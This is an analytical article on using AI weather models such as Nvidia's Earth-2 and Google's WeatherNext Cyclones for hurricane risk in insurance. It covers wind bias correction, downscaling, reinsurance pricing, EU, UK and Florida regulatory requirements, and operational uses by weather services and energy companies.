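Different definitions of wind can cause errors of similar size. IBTrACS records sustained winds, weather models give an instantaneous value for a whole grid cell, and much of the damage comes from gusts lasting a few seconds. Under the cube rule, overestimating the ratio of gusts to sustained wind by 5% adds about 16% to the estimated loss.

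### Correcting the winds statistically

Nvidia says AXA's surface winds need bias correction and downscaling before they are suitable for risk assessment, but not which methods AXA uses. One common correction is quantile mapping, which Gao lists among the options for AI-generated storms. It replaces each simulated wind speed with the observed speed of the same rank:

$$v' = F_{\text{obs}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{sim}}(v)\big)$$

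Here $F_{\text{sim}}(v)$ is the share of simulated storms with peak winds below $v$, and $F_{\text{obs}}^{-1}$ gives the peak wind speed that the same share of observed storms stays below. If 5% of simulated hurricanes exceed 38 metres per second and 5% of observed ones exceed 60, a simulated peak of 38 becomes 60.

This works well where there are plenty of observations. But the strongest storm in a thousand simulated ones may have no counterpart in the record, so the modeller has to extend the observed distribution with a fitted curve. The intensity of the rarest hurricanes then depends mainly on that curve, as it would without the AI model. The ensemble still contributes new tracks and new sequences of storms.

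Quantile mapping also assumes that the network ranks its storms correctly, even if all of them are too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues found a realistic link between wind and pressure in Google's models, which offers some support for this assumption. In the 2025 storms, the rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. These correlations don't show that the right storms became the strongest, and nobody appears to have published the same check for hurricanes in the fifth week of an SFNO rollout.

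Maier-Gerber and colleagues correct each storm individually. Their system, AIFS-TC, learns to predict AIFS's errors from the forecast track and intensity and from the wind, temperature and humidity around the cyclone. It combines decision trees with a neural network that processes maps of these conditions. They trained it on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on storms from 2025, where it reduced the average wind error from almost −29 knots to about −2. For storms that strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day, the typical error fell from around 70 knots to 23.

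Such a correction can be simple. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) found that even linear models could extract useful information about intensity from AI forecasts. Although a coarse map can't show the eyewall, it shows much of the environment that determines how strong the eyewall can become.

AIFS-TC is hard to apply to synthetic seasons because it was trained by comparing each forecast with the storm that followed, and a hurricane that forms in week five of a simulation has no real counterpart. An insurer would have to train the correction on short forecasts and hope that the network makes the same errors later in the run. AIFS-TC also still underestimates the peak intensity of some rapidly strengthening storms, which are among the storms insurers most need to get right.

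### Adding the missing detail

Downscaling is meant to restore the eyewall itself. CorrDiff, Nvidia's downscaling model, is trained on pairs of coarse and detailed maps and works in two steps. First, a network predicts the average detailed map for a given coarse map. This average is too smooth, so a diffusion model then adds random detail, using what it has learned about how real detailed maps differ from the average. Repeating the second step gives several possible eyewalls for the same coarse hurricane.

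Published tests of similar methods are promising but show that the details of training matter. *Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models* (2026) tested one on Cyclone Idalia, whose central pressure fell to about 942 hPa before it reached Florida in August 2023. Without extra training on very noisy examples, the model missed the lowest pressures and the highest winds. The study also found that downscaling could move the cyclone as well as strengthen it. If a model downscales each map separately, a simulated storm could jump between time steps and put the damage in the wrong towns.

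*Kilometer-Scale AI Downscaling of Atlantic Hurricanes with Generative Ensembles* (Sha, 2026) reduces that risk by making each detailed map depend on the one before. A regional network turns coarse three-hourly weather data into detailed hourly weather over the southeastern United States. A diffusion model then produces an ensemble of winds, rain and other hazards. The system remained stable over entire Atlantic hurricane seasons and represented extremes much better than a deterministic version.

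For AXA, a downscaling model would have to work with SFNO's storms rather than the ones it trained on. If SFNO's hurricanes are weaker than those in the training pairs, the eyewall the model adds will probably be too weak as well. Downscaling also changes the winds, so it makes sense to fit the statistical correction after downscaling. A correction fitted to the coarse winds and applied to the detailed ones could correct for the same weakness twice.

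A third approach takes only the tracks and the surrounding weather from the AI model and calculates storm intensity with physics. *SPIN (v1.0)* (Gao and Xi, 2026; a different Gao) generated tracks with NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines a physics solver with a neural network, and passed them to FAST, which solves two equations for a storm's maximum sustained wind. Fourteen simulations of each year from 1980 to 2022 gave about 52,000 tracks, or 86 per simulated year, close to the roughly 90 storms that actually form each year.

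SPIN uses observed sea temperatures and runs through whole years, so it can link storms across a season, which AXA's six-week blocks can't. Gao and Xi report that it reproduces many observed features, including how often landfalls of a given strength occur in different regions. But they tuned the tracker in each ocean basin to match the observed number of storms, so the agreement in numbers is not independent evidence. They ran FAST ten times on each track and describe the result as 6,020 years, but it contains only 602 years of different tracks. FAST gives one maximum wind per storm, so an insurer would still need another model to estimate the wind at each location.

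### What AXA has published since

By May 2026, AXA had added downscaling to its plans and widened their scope from North Atlantic hurricanes to tropical cyclones worldwide. The wider scope matters for a global insurer because an active season in one ocean can coincide with a quiet one in another. Rakotoarimanga and colleagues aim to use their hundreds of downscaled ensembles to generate thousands of synthetic cyclone seasons, but their conference abstract gives no storm frequencies, wind speeds or losses.

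The October 2026 study by Chalumeau and colleagues is the only substantial set of results from AXA's researchers since then. It tests forecasts rather than an event set, but some of its results still bear on the choice of model. For storms in 2021–23, FourCastNet3's position forecasts became steadily less accurate from Category 1 to Category 5, while ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was least accurate for Category 2 storms and improved for stronger ones. FourCastNet3's weakness in the strongest storms matters to insurers because those storms cause their largest losses.

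The study also examined wind footprints, which show the highest wind at each location over the forecast and are close to the input a catastrophe model uses. The footprints from all the AI ensembles had too little spread. The wind in the reference data was too often stronger or weaker than in every member, so losses calculated from these footprints would span too narrow a range.

As of early December 2026, AXA does not appear to have published landfall rates or losses from its synthetic seasons. In January, Nvidia described the work as research and development, and nothing published since suggests that AXA uses these storms to set prices or capital.

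### Gao's fifty-year simulation

Gao proposed a much longer simulation than AXA's six-week runs. Starting from one day of ERA5, Gao had FourCastNet produce a ten-day forecast, used its last day to start the next forecast, and repeated this 1,825 times to obtain 50 years of weather. FourCastNet already uses its own output as input for the next step, so joining the forecasts this way amounts to a single 50-year rollout. Unlike AXA's design, Gao's gives the network no real weather after the first day to correct its course.

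The run took 65 hours on one GPU and produced 2,157 cyclones over North America and the nearby oceans. The storms rotated in the right direction, had calm centres and were mostly 1,000 to 3,000 km across. Gao saw no sign that the simulation was breaking down, even though the network was built for ten-day forecasts.

The 2,157 simulated cyclones are still far from a hurricane catalogue. They include winter storms as well as tropical ones, and Gao doesn't give separate numbers. The analysis covers only the area north of 25°N, which leaves out the Caribbean and the part of the Gulf where Milton formed. Gao compares the simulated rate of about 43 cyclones a year with real rates of 25–35 large ones, or up to 100 if weak ones count, a range so wide that almost any plausible result would fit it.

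The storms are also too weak, and Gao has not yet corrected them. Gao's description of the model doesn't make clear which network was run, which someone would need to know to repeat the experiment. Gao describes FourCastNet 2 as having the original FourCastNet's design, with 20 variables, but also says that it uses spherical transforms, the defining feature of SFNO.

For a 10,000-year catalogue, Gao suggests restarting from ERA5 every five years to limit accumulated errors. Each run would still be more than 40 times as long as AXA's blocks. NeuralGCM, which its developers built partly for long simulations, became unstable in about 1.75% of Gao and Xi's simulated months, and they had to replace those runs. An insurer running FourCastNet for decades at a time would need at least the same kind of monitoring, and would also need to check that the simulated climate had not drifted.

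### Google's cyclone model

Google DeepMind has tried to fix weak winds during training. Its paper *WeatherNext* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained jointly on global weather maps and the IBTrACS records of nearly 5,000 storms. The model predicts each cyclone's track, maximum wind and wind extent alongside the global weather. Its grid is about as coarse as SFNO's, but it can learn a storm's observed strength without resolving the eyewall on that grid.

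In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of both track and intensity were about as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier leading models. Its typical three-day errors were around 100 km in position and 11 knots in wind speed. Google's developers say they don't fully understand why such a coarse model predicts intensity so well.

The US National Hurricane Center began using the model in 2025, and it helped the centre forecast Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening and landfall in Jamaica. Jimenez-Sanchez (2026) reports in *AI integration expands insurance toolbox for tropical cyclone forecasting* that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re judged the model consistently better than conventional models on Atlantic tracks over that season. But it did worse than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on western Pacific tracks, and was less skilful on intensity, especially when storms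 strengthened quickly.

The model's 2026 forecasts show a similar difference between track and intensity. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, by early September, the model's five-day track errors in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the Hurricane Center's. Its intensity forecasts only matched those of the centre's forecasters, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than both.

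In October, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm. Google's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day too late, according to Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. The season's error figures come from James Franklin, and the Isaias analysis comes from Wallace Hogsett's company. Both men co-wrote Google's paper on the model, but other forecasters can check the same forecasts.

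On 6 August 2026 Google released the code and trained weights of WeatherNext Cyclones and WeatherNext 2 under licences that allow commercial use (van Weelie, 2026, *Google DeepMind open sources WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones*). An insurer can now run the models on its own computers. Google ran 1,000 ensemble members per storm in 2026, up from 50 the year before. Each 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so 10,000 forecasts of Milton would take under 170 chip-hours.

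For rerunning individual storms, WeatherNext Cyclones looks like a better choice than SFNO. Its track forecasts have been accurate in real seasons, and its wind speeds need less correction. Insurers should take wind speeds from the cyclone forecasts rather than from WeatherNext 2's weather maps, because Chalumeau and colleagues found that the maps' peak winds were still too weak.

Google's model cannot yet replace AXA's synthetic seasons. Google tested forecasts of up to 15 days, which leaves little time for a new hurricane to form and cross the Atlantic after the first week is discarded. Before using the model for longer runs, an insurer would have to check that it still produces the right number of storms. The forecasts of wind extent describe how far winds of a given strength reach from the storm's centre, so estimating the gust at a particular house would require a further model of the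 wind field and the local terrain.

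## Using the results in pricing, capital and reinsurance

Neither AXA nor JBA has published insured losses from its simulated weather, so outsiders can't yet judge how well an AI ensemble would support pricing or capital decisions. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, notes that these decisions require a probability for each event and a model of how often events occur and how they depend on each other, which an ensemble of short-term forecasts can't supply.

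### Estimating losses as a storm approaches

AI ensembles are closest to ready for estimating losses from a forecast event, because this needs no annual probabilities. The insurer runs each member's winds or flood depths through its damage and policy calculations to get one loss per member. Suppose that out of 1,000 members, 700 miss the insured area, 200 cause losses averaging $50 million and 100 cause losses averaging $400 million. The expected loss is $50 million, but the insurer also has to prepare for a 10% chance of losing about $400 million. That risk affects how many claims adjusters it sends, how much cash it keeps available and whether it expects its reinsurance to pay. The reinsurer Gen Re expects frequent ensemble updates to make reserves more precise while a catastrophe is still unfolding.

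The ensemble must first give reliable track probabilities and a realistic spread of winds. The AI wind footprints that Chalumeau and colleagues tested had too little spread, so a range of losses calculated from them would be too narrow. But the insurer would soon discover the error, because it can compare the forecast with claims within weeks of every storm, which is not possible for an estimate of a 1-in-200-year loss.

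### Stress-testing a vendor's catastrophe model

Most insurers license their catastrophe models from specialist vendors. If the software accepts outside events, an insurer can run AI-generated storms through the vendor's damage and policy calculations. For example, the most expensive hurricane in the vendor's catalogue might cost the insurer $900 million, while an AI storm that strikes two cities would cost $1.1 billion. The insurer can then ask the vendor whether the catalogue contains any storm on a similar path and, if not, why.

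For this purpose, the AI-generated storm only has to be physically plausible, so the insurer doesn't need to estimate its probability. The insurer can check plausibility by rerunning the storm in a regional physics model.

If a network makes hurricanes too weak and its storms still cost more than the worst storm in the vendor's catalogue, the catalogue probably has a gap. The vendor may still be right if the network's storms cost less. The insurer therefore has to know which way the network is biased, because some networks overpredict extremes. WeatherNext 2, for example, predicted the most extreme winds too often ten days ahead.

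### Pricing a reinsurance layer

A reinsurer usually covers one slice of an insurer's losses, called a layer. Suppose it pays the part of any hurricane loss between $200 million and $300 million. Its expected annual cost, in millions of dollars, is approximately

$$\int_{200}^{300} P(L > x)\,dx$$

where $P(L > x)$ is the annual chance of a hurricane that costs the insurer more than $x$ million.

In Guy Carpenter's example, the 1-in-200-year loss is $300 million. If the probability of exceeding a loss falls to a quarter each time the loss doubles, then $P(L > x) = 0.005\,(300/x)^2$, with $x$ in millions of dollars, and the reinsurer pays an average of $750,000 a year in claims on the layer. The price would be higher, to cover expenses and the capital the reinsurer holds to pay large claims.

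Suppose the ensemble's winds are 10% too weak. Under the cube rule, every loss comes out 27% too low. The calculated cost of the layer falls by 47%, to about $400,000, because many storms that should reach the layer no longer do. A reinsurer that trusted this figure would charge far too little.

The ensemble would first have to produce the right number of landfalls, by strength, on each stretch of insured coast. For contracts that cover several events in a year, it would also need to cluster those events realistically. The reinsurer should not add a separate correlation between neighbouring buildings for the shared storm. As Blier-Wong notes, the simulated wind field already makes their losses rise together, so any further allowance for correlation should cover only damage and repair costs.

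### Setting triggers for parametric cover

Parametric insurance pays a fixed sum when a measured quantity, such as the wind at a named weather station, crosses a trigger. The payment doesn't depend on the damage, so a policyholder can suffer a large loss and receive nothing. An ensemble can help with choosing the trigger by showing how often the policy would pay and how often it would pay nothing despite serious damage.

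For a wind-based trigger, the simulated quantity has to match the measured one. A station records the wind at one point, while SFNO gives one value for a whole grid cell. Under the assumptions of the reinsurance example, simulated winds that were 10% too weak would make a 1-in-100-year trigger look like a 1-in-188-year one. A trigger based on a hurricane's track, such as passing within 50 km of a port, would suit AI models better because they forecast a hurricane's track better than its strength.

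Gen Re also expects frequent AI forecasts to help recalibrate triggers, but this seems doubtful for ordinary annual cover. A new forecast changes the odds for the next two weeks, but the insurer has to set the trigger before the policy starts, using the odds for the whole year.

### Setting capital

EU and UK rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of possible years. This requirement covers all of the insurer's risks together, so the hurricane loss distribution is one of many inputs, though it may be the most important one for an insurer with most of its business in Florida.

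The same example shows why a larger ensemble may not help. The true 1-in-200-year hurricane loss is $300 million. An analyst simulates independent seasons, records the costliest hurricane in each and ranks them. With 1,000 seasons, the fifth-largest loss is the estimate, and with 10,000 it is the 50th-largest. The table gives the range that would contain 95% of such estimates:

| Simulated seasons | Winds correct | Winds 10% too weak |
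|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $210m to $527m | $153m to $384m |
| 10,000 | $264m to $348m | $192m to $254m |
| 100,000 | $287m to $314m | $210m to $229m |

More seasons narrow both ranges, but the biased one narrows around $219 million. With 1,000 seasons, the analyst might still get the true figure of $300 million by luck, but with 10,000 that figure is well outside the range. The narrower range also makes the biased estimate look much more trustworthy.

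With correct winds, going from 1,000 seasons to 10,000 cuts the root-mean-square error from $86 million to $22 million. With winds that are too weak, the error falls only from $87 million to $81 million. The wind error adds little to the total at 1,000 seasons, where sampling error dominates, but accounts for nearly all of it at 10,000.

The winds would have to be accurate to within about 2.5%, or little more than 1 metre per second in a gust of 50 metres per second, for their error to matter no more than the sampling error at 10,000 seasons. A statistical correction can reduce the bias, but its accuracy depends on how many real hurricanes people have measured, and simulating more seasons doesn't increase that number.

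Blier-Wong also warns that insurers who reuse the same models come to depend on shared predictions. If several insurers downloaded the same SFNO checkpoints and overlooked the same error in predicted winds, they could all be short of capital after the same hurricane.

### What EU and UK supervisors would require

An insurer can calculate its capital requirement with a standard formula or, if its supervisor agrees, with its own internal model. An AI event set would be an input to the internal model.

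The EU's Solvency II rules do not exclude the use of an AI ensemble. Article 121 of the directive (*Statistical quality standards*) prescribes no particular method, but it requires insurers to justify their assumptions to the supervisor and to use accurate, complete and appropriate data, which they must update at least once a year. It is unclear whether these data requirements would cover a neural network's training data. ERA5 data would also be hard to call accurate for hurricanes without a correction, because its cyclone winds are too weak.

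Article 120, the *Use test*, requires an insurer to show that its internal model plays an important role in its decisions. An event set that the capital team uses but the underwriters ignore would probably fail this test.

Under Article 126 (published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, as *External models and data*), an outside model must meet the same requirements as one the insurer built, so downloading the network from Nvidia would not make approval easier. *Article 247* (2014) of the accompanying regulation also requires insurers to monitor the limitations of outside models and data.

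The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has similar rules but spells out more of the detail. The PRA's *Solvency Capital Requirement* rules on internal models would probably lead to a file like this for an AI event set:

| UK requirement | What the insurer would need to document |
|---|---|
| Understand third-party parts well enough to challenge them | Training data and years, grid size, missing variables such as rain or sea temperature, and known errors in wind |
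| Test results against experience | Simulated landfalls, winds and losses compared with the record, including storms outside the training data |
| Test sensitivity to key assumptions | Results with other checkpoints, starting years, storm-tracking thresholds and wind corrections |
| State when the model does not work effectively | Hazards, regions and storm strengths for which the insurer should not use it |
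| Control changes | The exact weights, software and random seeds, and the changes that count as major |

People independent of the model's developers must validate it. The insurer's board must understand the model's general method, its limitations and the main expert judgements behind it. The PRA must approve any major change in advance, and replacing the whole hurricane catalogue would very likely count as one for an insurer with large hurricane exposure. An open model helps here because the insurer can keep one set of weights for years, so a new release from Nvidia doesn't alter its capital figure.

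Testing against experience, which is also in EIOPA's *Validation standards* (Article 124), is the hardest requirement to meet. Fifty years of records can't confirm a 1-in-200-year loss from any model. Conventional catastrophe models have the same problem, but they have long been used and reviewed. An insurer proposing an AI event set would have to show that the set gets 1-in-10-year and 1-in-20-year losses right, and then explain why its rarer losses differ from those in the vendors' models.

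The UK rules can allow a model that fails some requirements. The applicant can name those requirements and explain why its model fails them, and the PRA can impose a safeguard to offset the weakness. For example, an insurer might use AI-generated tracks and hold extra capital because the winds are uncertain. It would still have to make all reasonable efforts to fix the problem.

### Florida's hurricane commission

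Florida insurers must support their residential hurricane rates with a model that a state panel of experts has accepted, and state law forbids them to modify that model. An insurer therefore can't blend its own AI-generated storms into an accepted vendor model to justify a rate, but it could still use them to decide how much reinsurance to buy.

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology adopted its latest standards on 28 October 2025. Its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) includes a new standard, G-3, on artificial intelligence. Under G-3, modelling firms must document their AI policy, whether each AI model is in-house, proprietary or open source, how they trained and ran it, and how they measured its effectiveness. A second new standard covers AI that helps write the software.

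G-3 is about documentation and sets no accuracy test of its own. An AI event set would have to pass the same scientific tests as any other:

- Landfall rates must agree with the record for each stretch of coast, or the firm must justify the difference. The reference record has 75 Florida landfalls in 125 years, only three of them in Category 5.
- Wind fields must be consistent with real storms. Reviewers compare them in detail with observations of hurricanes Charley, Wilma, Irma and Michael.
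- Winds must weaken over rougher ground and become more lopsided as a storm moves faster.
- Sampling error must be below 2.5% of the average annual loss in each county.

The last of these would be hard to meet even if the network's winds were perfect. Reviewers look at Nassau County, in the northeast corner of the state, a region with three landfalls in the 125 years. If only direct hits on that region mattered and each cost the same, reducing the error to 2.5% would take 1,600 simulated hits, or about 67,000 simulated years. Counting storms that cross from other coasts would reduce that number, and allowing for differences in cost between storms would increase it. The standard allows sampling methods that concentrate on the important storms, but without them 10,000 simulated seasons would probably not be enough.

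Raw SFNO hurricanes would almost certainly fail the commission's review, because one of its principles rules out models that systematically understate results. A more promising design would take hurricane tracks from the network and winds from a conventional wind-field model, which a firm can build to meet the wind standards. As with any model, acceptance would apply to one version, so a firm that switched networks would have to return to the commission.

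### Should AI or physics create the storms?

Nguyen and Orfanos (2026), in *Forecasting What Has Never Happened*, propose a division of labour. Their prize-winning essay, published by the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, argues that AI weather models interpolate between past events, while physics-based models can go beyond them. Their workflow, FACT, has four steps:

1. Forecast with AI. Generate hundreds or thousands of scenarios with a generative model such as GenCast, overlay them on the insured buildings and make a shortlist of the dangerous ones.
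2. Anchor to physics. Rerun the shortlist in a high-resolution physics model or a vendor's hazard module to correct the peak winds, rain and surge, and record what changed.
3. Calibrate to exposure. Calculate damage and losses, before and after reinsurance, and look for hazards that are new to a region but familiar elsewhere.
4. Tie to governance. Use the results in pricing and risk limits, test them against later events and report the limitations to boards and regulators.

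This design is good for finding scenarios, and it reserves the computationally intensive physics model for the shortlisted storms. It is less suited to calculating capital, because the shortlist depends on the AI model's own footprints. If the AI model makes a storm much too weak, the storm may never reach the physics model. Storms left off the shortlist also keep their uncorrected losses, which distorts the loss curve.

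Random sampling would solve much of this. An insurer with 10,000 storms could rerun the worst 100 and a random 100 of the other 9,900, giving each random storm a weight of 99. Simulating 15 days for each of the 200 storms on ECMWF's 9 km model would take about 19,000 processor-hours.

Nguyen and Orfanos also suggest wording for an insurer's own assessment of its risks and solvency: "Frequency and track derived from AI ensembles; intensity anchored by physics-based models." They believe this satisfies the requirement to understand a model's components. The description is clear, but a supervisor would want evidence for it, especially for the frequency claim, because a set of GenCast forecasts from a single date can't show how often events occur.

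They also call the weakness at the extremes structural. Newer evidence mostly supports this for hurricane winds, but AI ensembles outperformed ECMWF's on record heat in the October 2026 tests.

The broker WTW makes the case for large ensembles built without AI. *Understanding present day natural catastrophe risk using large ensembles of weather data* (Priestley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) collects physics-based seasonal forecasts, which start every month, run for six or seven months and have 25 to 50 members. The paper proposes that insurers use these forecasts to test catastrophe models, to make estimates of 1-in-100-year and 1-in-200-year losses more certain, and to find places where losses could accumulate unexpectedly.

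Their first results come from 1,200 simulated years of storms over the UK and Ireland. The strongest simulated gust over land is 116 mph, compared with 105 mph in the record for 1979 to 2020. The range for the central pressure of a 1-in-100-year storm narrows from 922–944 hPa to 932–937 hPa. They estimate that a gust as strong as Storm Daria's, the fifth-strongest in the record, has a return period of about 22 years.

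A larger sample alone would produce most of that narrowing. Going from 42 winters to 1,200 should shrink sampling error by a factor of about five, and the pressure range shrinks by a factor of 4.4. The article reports no test of whether the simulated gusts are too strong or too weak, so the warning about precise but wrong figures also applies to physics models. Priestley and colleagues also say that researchers can study 1-in-1,000-year events without extrapolating. But 1,200 years would contain only about one such event, with a 30% chance of none.

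The catastrophe-modelling firm Verisk combines the two methods in the opposite order from Nguyen and Orfanos. It starts with a physics-based climate model, then uses AI to correct the frequency and intensity of extremes and add local detail. Verisk says this is already an integral part of its catastrophe models, not a pilot. The firm also uses AI to produce storm footprints, simulate wildfire spread and identify building features in images. Its article is evidence that AI is in commercial use, but it gives no accuracy figures to show that the results are better.

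Verisk and Nguyen and Orfanos disagree less than they appear to about whether AI or physics should correct hurricane intensities, because they mean different kinds of physics model. Verisk relies on AI to correct the intensities from a global climate model, which has a coarse grid and makes hurricanes too weak, much as SFNO does. Nguyen and Orfanos would correct AI's intensities by rerunning storms in physics models that have fine grids and cover a few days of one storm.

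The main disagreement is over whether physics or AI models should determine which storms occur and how often. Verisk calls physics "a prerequisite" for results that a firm can defend to regulators. The EU, UK and Florida rules require justification and testing whatever the method, but they don't require physics. Verisk also has a commercial interest here, because cheap, open AI event sets would compete with its products. Still, for simulating whole seasons, a physics model that includes the ocean has a practical advantage over SFNO, which leaves it out.

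A useful test would be to run an AI event set, a physics-based ensemble and a vendor's catalogue through the same damage model for the same portfolio, then compare the 1-in-10-year to 1-in-50-year losses with actual claims. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

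## Where energy companies, weather services and financial firms use Earth-2

Weather services and energy companies are further along in using Earth-2 than insurers, probably partly because they can check tomorrow's forecast within a day. In January 2026, Nvidia said that three organisations outside insurance were running its models operationally. Most of these uses are ordinary forecasts of the next hours or days, and the announcement gives no ensemble size for any of them.

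The table gives each organisation's status in the announcement's own terms. The last column adds other public evidence, some of it older.

| Organisation | Model | Purpose | Status in January 2026 | Other public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightband | Medium Range | Daily global forecasts | Running operationally | No public change |
| Israel Meteorological Service | CorrDiff | Rain forecasts at 2.5 km | In operation; plans to use Nowcasting | Police, fire and road agencies have begun to adopt the forecasts |
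| GCL | Not specified | Output of solar plants | Running in operation | No public change |
| Southwest Power Pool, with Hitachi | Nowcasting, FourCastNet3 | Wind forecasts for the same and the next day | Using | Hitachi describes a different main aim |
| S&P Global Energy | CorrDiff | Local climate risk | "Harnessing" | No public change |
| Eni | FourCastNet, CorrDiff | Weather and gas demand weeks ahead | "Intensively testing" | Absent from Eni's list of supercomputer uses |
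| TotalEnergies | Nowcasting | Short-term risks to energy systems | Evaluating | No public change |
| The Weather Company | Nowcasting | Local severe weather | Evaluating | No public change |
| US National Weather Service | The new models | Forecasting workflows | Evaluating | No public change |
| Taiwan's Central Weather Administration | Not specified | Weather forecasting | Named only | Early user of Earth-2's cloud service for typhoons |
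| MetDesk | Not specified | Energy trading | Named only | Nvidia article on its trading work, July 2024 |
| Jua | Not specified | Energy trading | Named only | No public change |

Some press reports overstated how far organizations had got with Earth-2. heise online wrote that energy companies such as TotalEnergies "use" Nowcasting, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches Earth-2 open AI weather forecast models and tools* (2026) said Eni was using Earth-2 tools. Press reports also understated progress. heise online said Israel was only testing CorrDiff, and TechRadar listed GCL among the companies still testing. Nvidia probably contributed to the confusion by describing everyone on its list as developers "tapping into Earth-2" and by quoting a TotalEnergies manager who praised what Nowcasting does for the business, although the company was still evaluating it.

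Nvidia says Taiwan's National Science and Technology Center for Disaster Reduction has deployed CorrDiff for disaster alerts. The center is separate from the Taiwanese weather agency on January's list.

### Israel's rain forecasts

The Israel Meteorological Service's system, F3, starts with a coarse forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model, and CorrDiff adds detail down to 2.5 km. According to Nvidia's undated customer story, the service trained the network to reproduce its own regional physics model, ICON, from the ECMWF forecast. F3 runs four times a day according to the customer story, but up to eight according to the January announcement.

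The forecasts help agencies decide which roads to close and where to send emergency crews. In early January, a storm dropped 150 mm of rain in six hours. Nvidia says the service mapped the expected flooding quickly enough for agencies to close roads.

Several members help because heavy rain often falls in narrow bands, and a forecast can easily put a band over the wrong town. F3 produces maps of the average and the 80th and 90th percentiles. If the true chance of flooding rain is 10%, an estimate from 50 independent members has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and 1,000 members would reduce that to about 1. An error of 4 points is probably small enough for deciding whether to close a road, so F3 has little need for thousands of members.

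Each place has only a 10% chance of getting more rain than the 90th-percentile map shows, and a storm that wet everywhere at once would be much rarer. Adding up the map over a river basin would therefore badly overestimate the flood. The ensemble members may also be too alike. If F3 makes them all from a single ECMWF forecast, they differ only in local detail, and none will show the storm arriving six hours later than that forecast predicts.

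Reducing the computing time for each ensemble member matters to Israel's weather service because it had limited computing power. Khain, Shtivelman and colleagues explain in *Israel uses ECMWF supercomputer to advance regional forecasting* that its cluster of about 1,400 processor cores could run a detailed regional forecast but not a regional ensemble. If each run took 90% less computing time, the service could do about ten runs in the time previously needed for one.

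The evidence for F3's accuracy is much weaker than the evidence for its speed. Amir Givati, who directs the service, said that after a recent rainstorm F3 was the best of its operational models for six-hour rainfall totals. In the customer story, he says it was "by far the best" when checked against radar, probably referring to the same storm. But even if a service's five models were equally good, each would come first in about one storm out of five. A season of forecasts scored against rain gauges would be much stronger evidence.

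Ynet's *Heavy rain, flooding risks loom across central Israel* (2026) independently confirms that the service issued a red-level warning on 1 January, with more than 50 mm of rain expected in some places within three to six hours. If this was the same storm, the public warning was right about the danger, but far more rain fell than the amount it mentioned. The article does not identify the model the forecasters relied on.

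There is also reason to expect F3 to be only about as good as ICON on average, because a network trained to copy a physics model also learns that model's systematic errors. Averaging several ensemble members can still improve the score. Nvidia calls F3's accuracy "comparable-to-better" but gives no figures. It also says that F3 saved Tel Aviv 20–30% of its preparedness budget, but doesn't show the calculation.

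The best outside evidence on CorrDiff comes from China. *China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* (2025) tested it on near-surface winds. The coarse ERA5 input had an average error of 1.1 metres per second for the east-west wind. CorrDiff's first step, which predicts the average detailed map, reduced the error to 0.70 in the best version. The second step, which adds random detail, raised it to 0.98.

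A good ensemble should produce that increase. If the random detail varies as much as the real detail, a single member's error should be about $\sqrt{2}$ times the error of the average, or 0.99 here. So CorrDiff's members seem to vary by about the right amount, at least for wind in that test. F3 is for rain, which is harder.

### Wind forecasts for a power grid

Southwest Power Pool operates the grid in part of the central United States. Grid operators use the next day's wind forecast to decide which power plants should be ready to run, and forecasts during the day to adjust the plants' output. Wind errors are costly because a turbine's output rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed until it reaches its maximum. Below that point, a wind speed forecast that is 10% too high overstates the power by about a third.

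An ensemble tells the operator how much reserve to hold. Suppose that a megawatt-hour of reserve costs $10 whether or not the operator uses it, and that a megawatt-hour of shortage costs $200. The operator should keep adding reserve until the chance of needing the last megawatt-hour falls to

$$\frac{10}{200} = 5\%$$

The operator therefore needs the 5th percentile of total wind output. Only two or three members of a 50-member ensemble fall below that level, so the estimate is rough. A 1,000-member ensemble has about 50. A few hundred members would be well worth having, but thousands would add little unless shortages cost far more than this. The members must also have realistic weather patterns across the whole region, because the operator's worst case is a lull that hits many wind farms at once.

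Neither of the two Earth-2 models is well suited to forecasting rapid changes in wind power. FourCastNet3 forecasts in six-hour steps, while wind power can rise or fall sharply within an hour. Nowcasting works on the right timescale, but it predicts satellite and radar images, so another model would have to convert those into wind at the turbines. Nvidia doesn't describe that step in its announcement.

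Southwest Power Pool does not appear to have published accuracy figures for its Earth-2 forecasts either. Hitachi Digital's *Southwest Power Pool (SPP) Partners with Hitachi to Develop Advanced AI Solution* gives the partnership's initial aim as cutting the time needed to study new generator connections by 80%. Constellation Research's *Southwest Power Pool building small AI factory to better simulate electric grid* (2025) describes a computing centre for simulating future demand, with a first phase due in late 2025 or early 2026. These sources confirm the partnership, but the claim about wind forecasts is based on one sentence from Nvidia.

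Xcel Energy, which was not on January's list, has given a fuller account. It serves millions of people in Colorado and sometimes shuts off power lines in high winds to keep them from starting wildfires. According to DISTRIBUTECH's *500 Meters and 48 Hours*, the summary of a conference talk planned for March 2027, Xcel has deployed a system built with Nvidia and the consultancy Accenture. A global ensemble supplies winds at a resolution of about 27 km, CorrDiff adds detail, and a program called WindNinja calculates how the terrain affects the wind. The system produces an hourly forecast at 500 metres, fine enough to distinguish a windy canyon from the plains below it.

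Xcel's team checked the system against 246 weather stations. They report that it beat HRRR, the US government's detailed short-range model, by roughly 25% on probabilistic accuracy, at lead times two to three days longer. This gives operators 36 to 48 more hours of warning.

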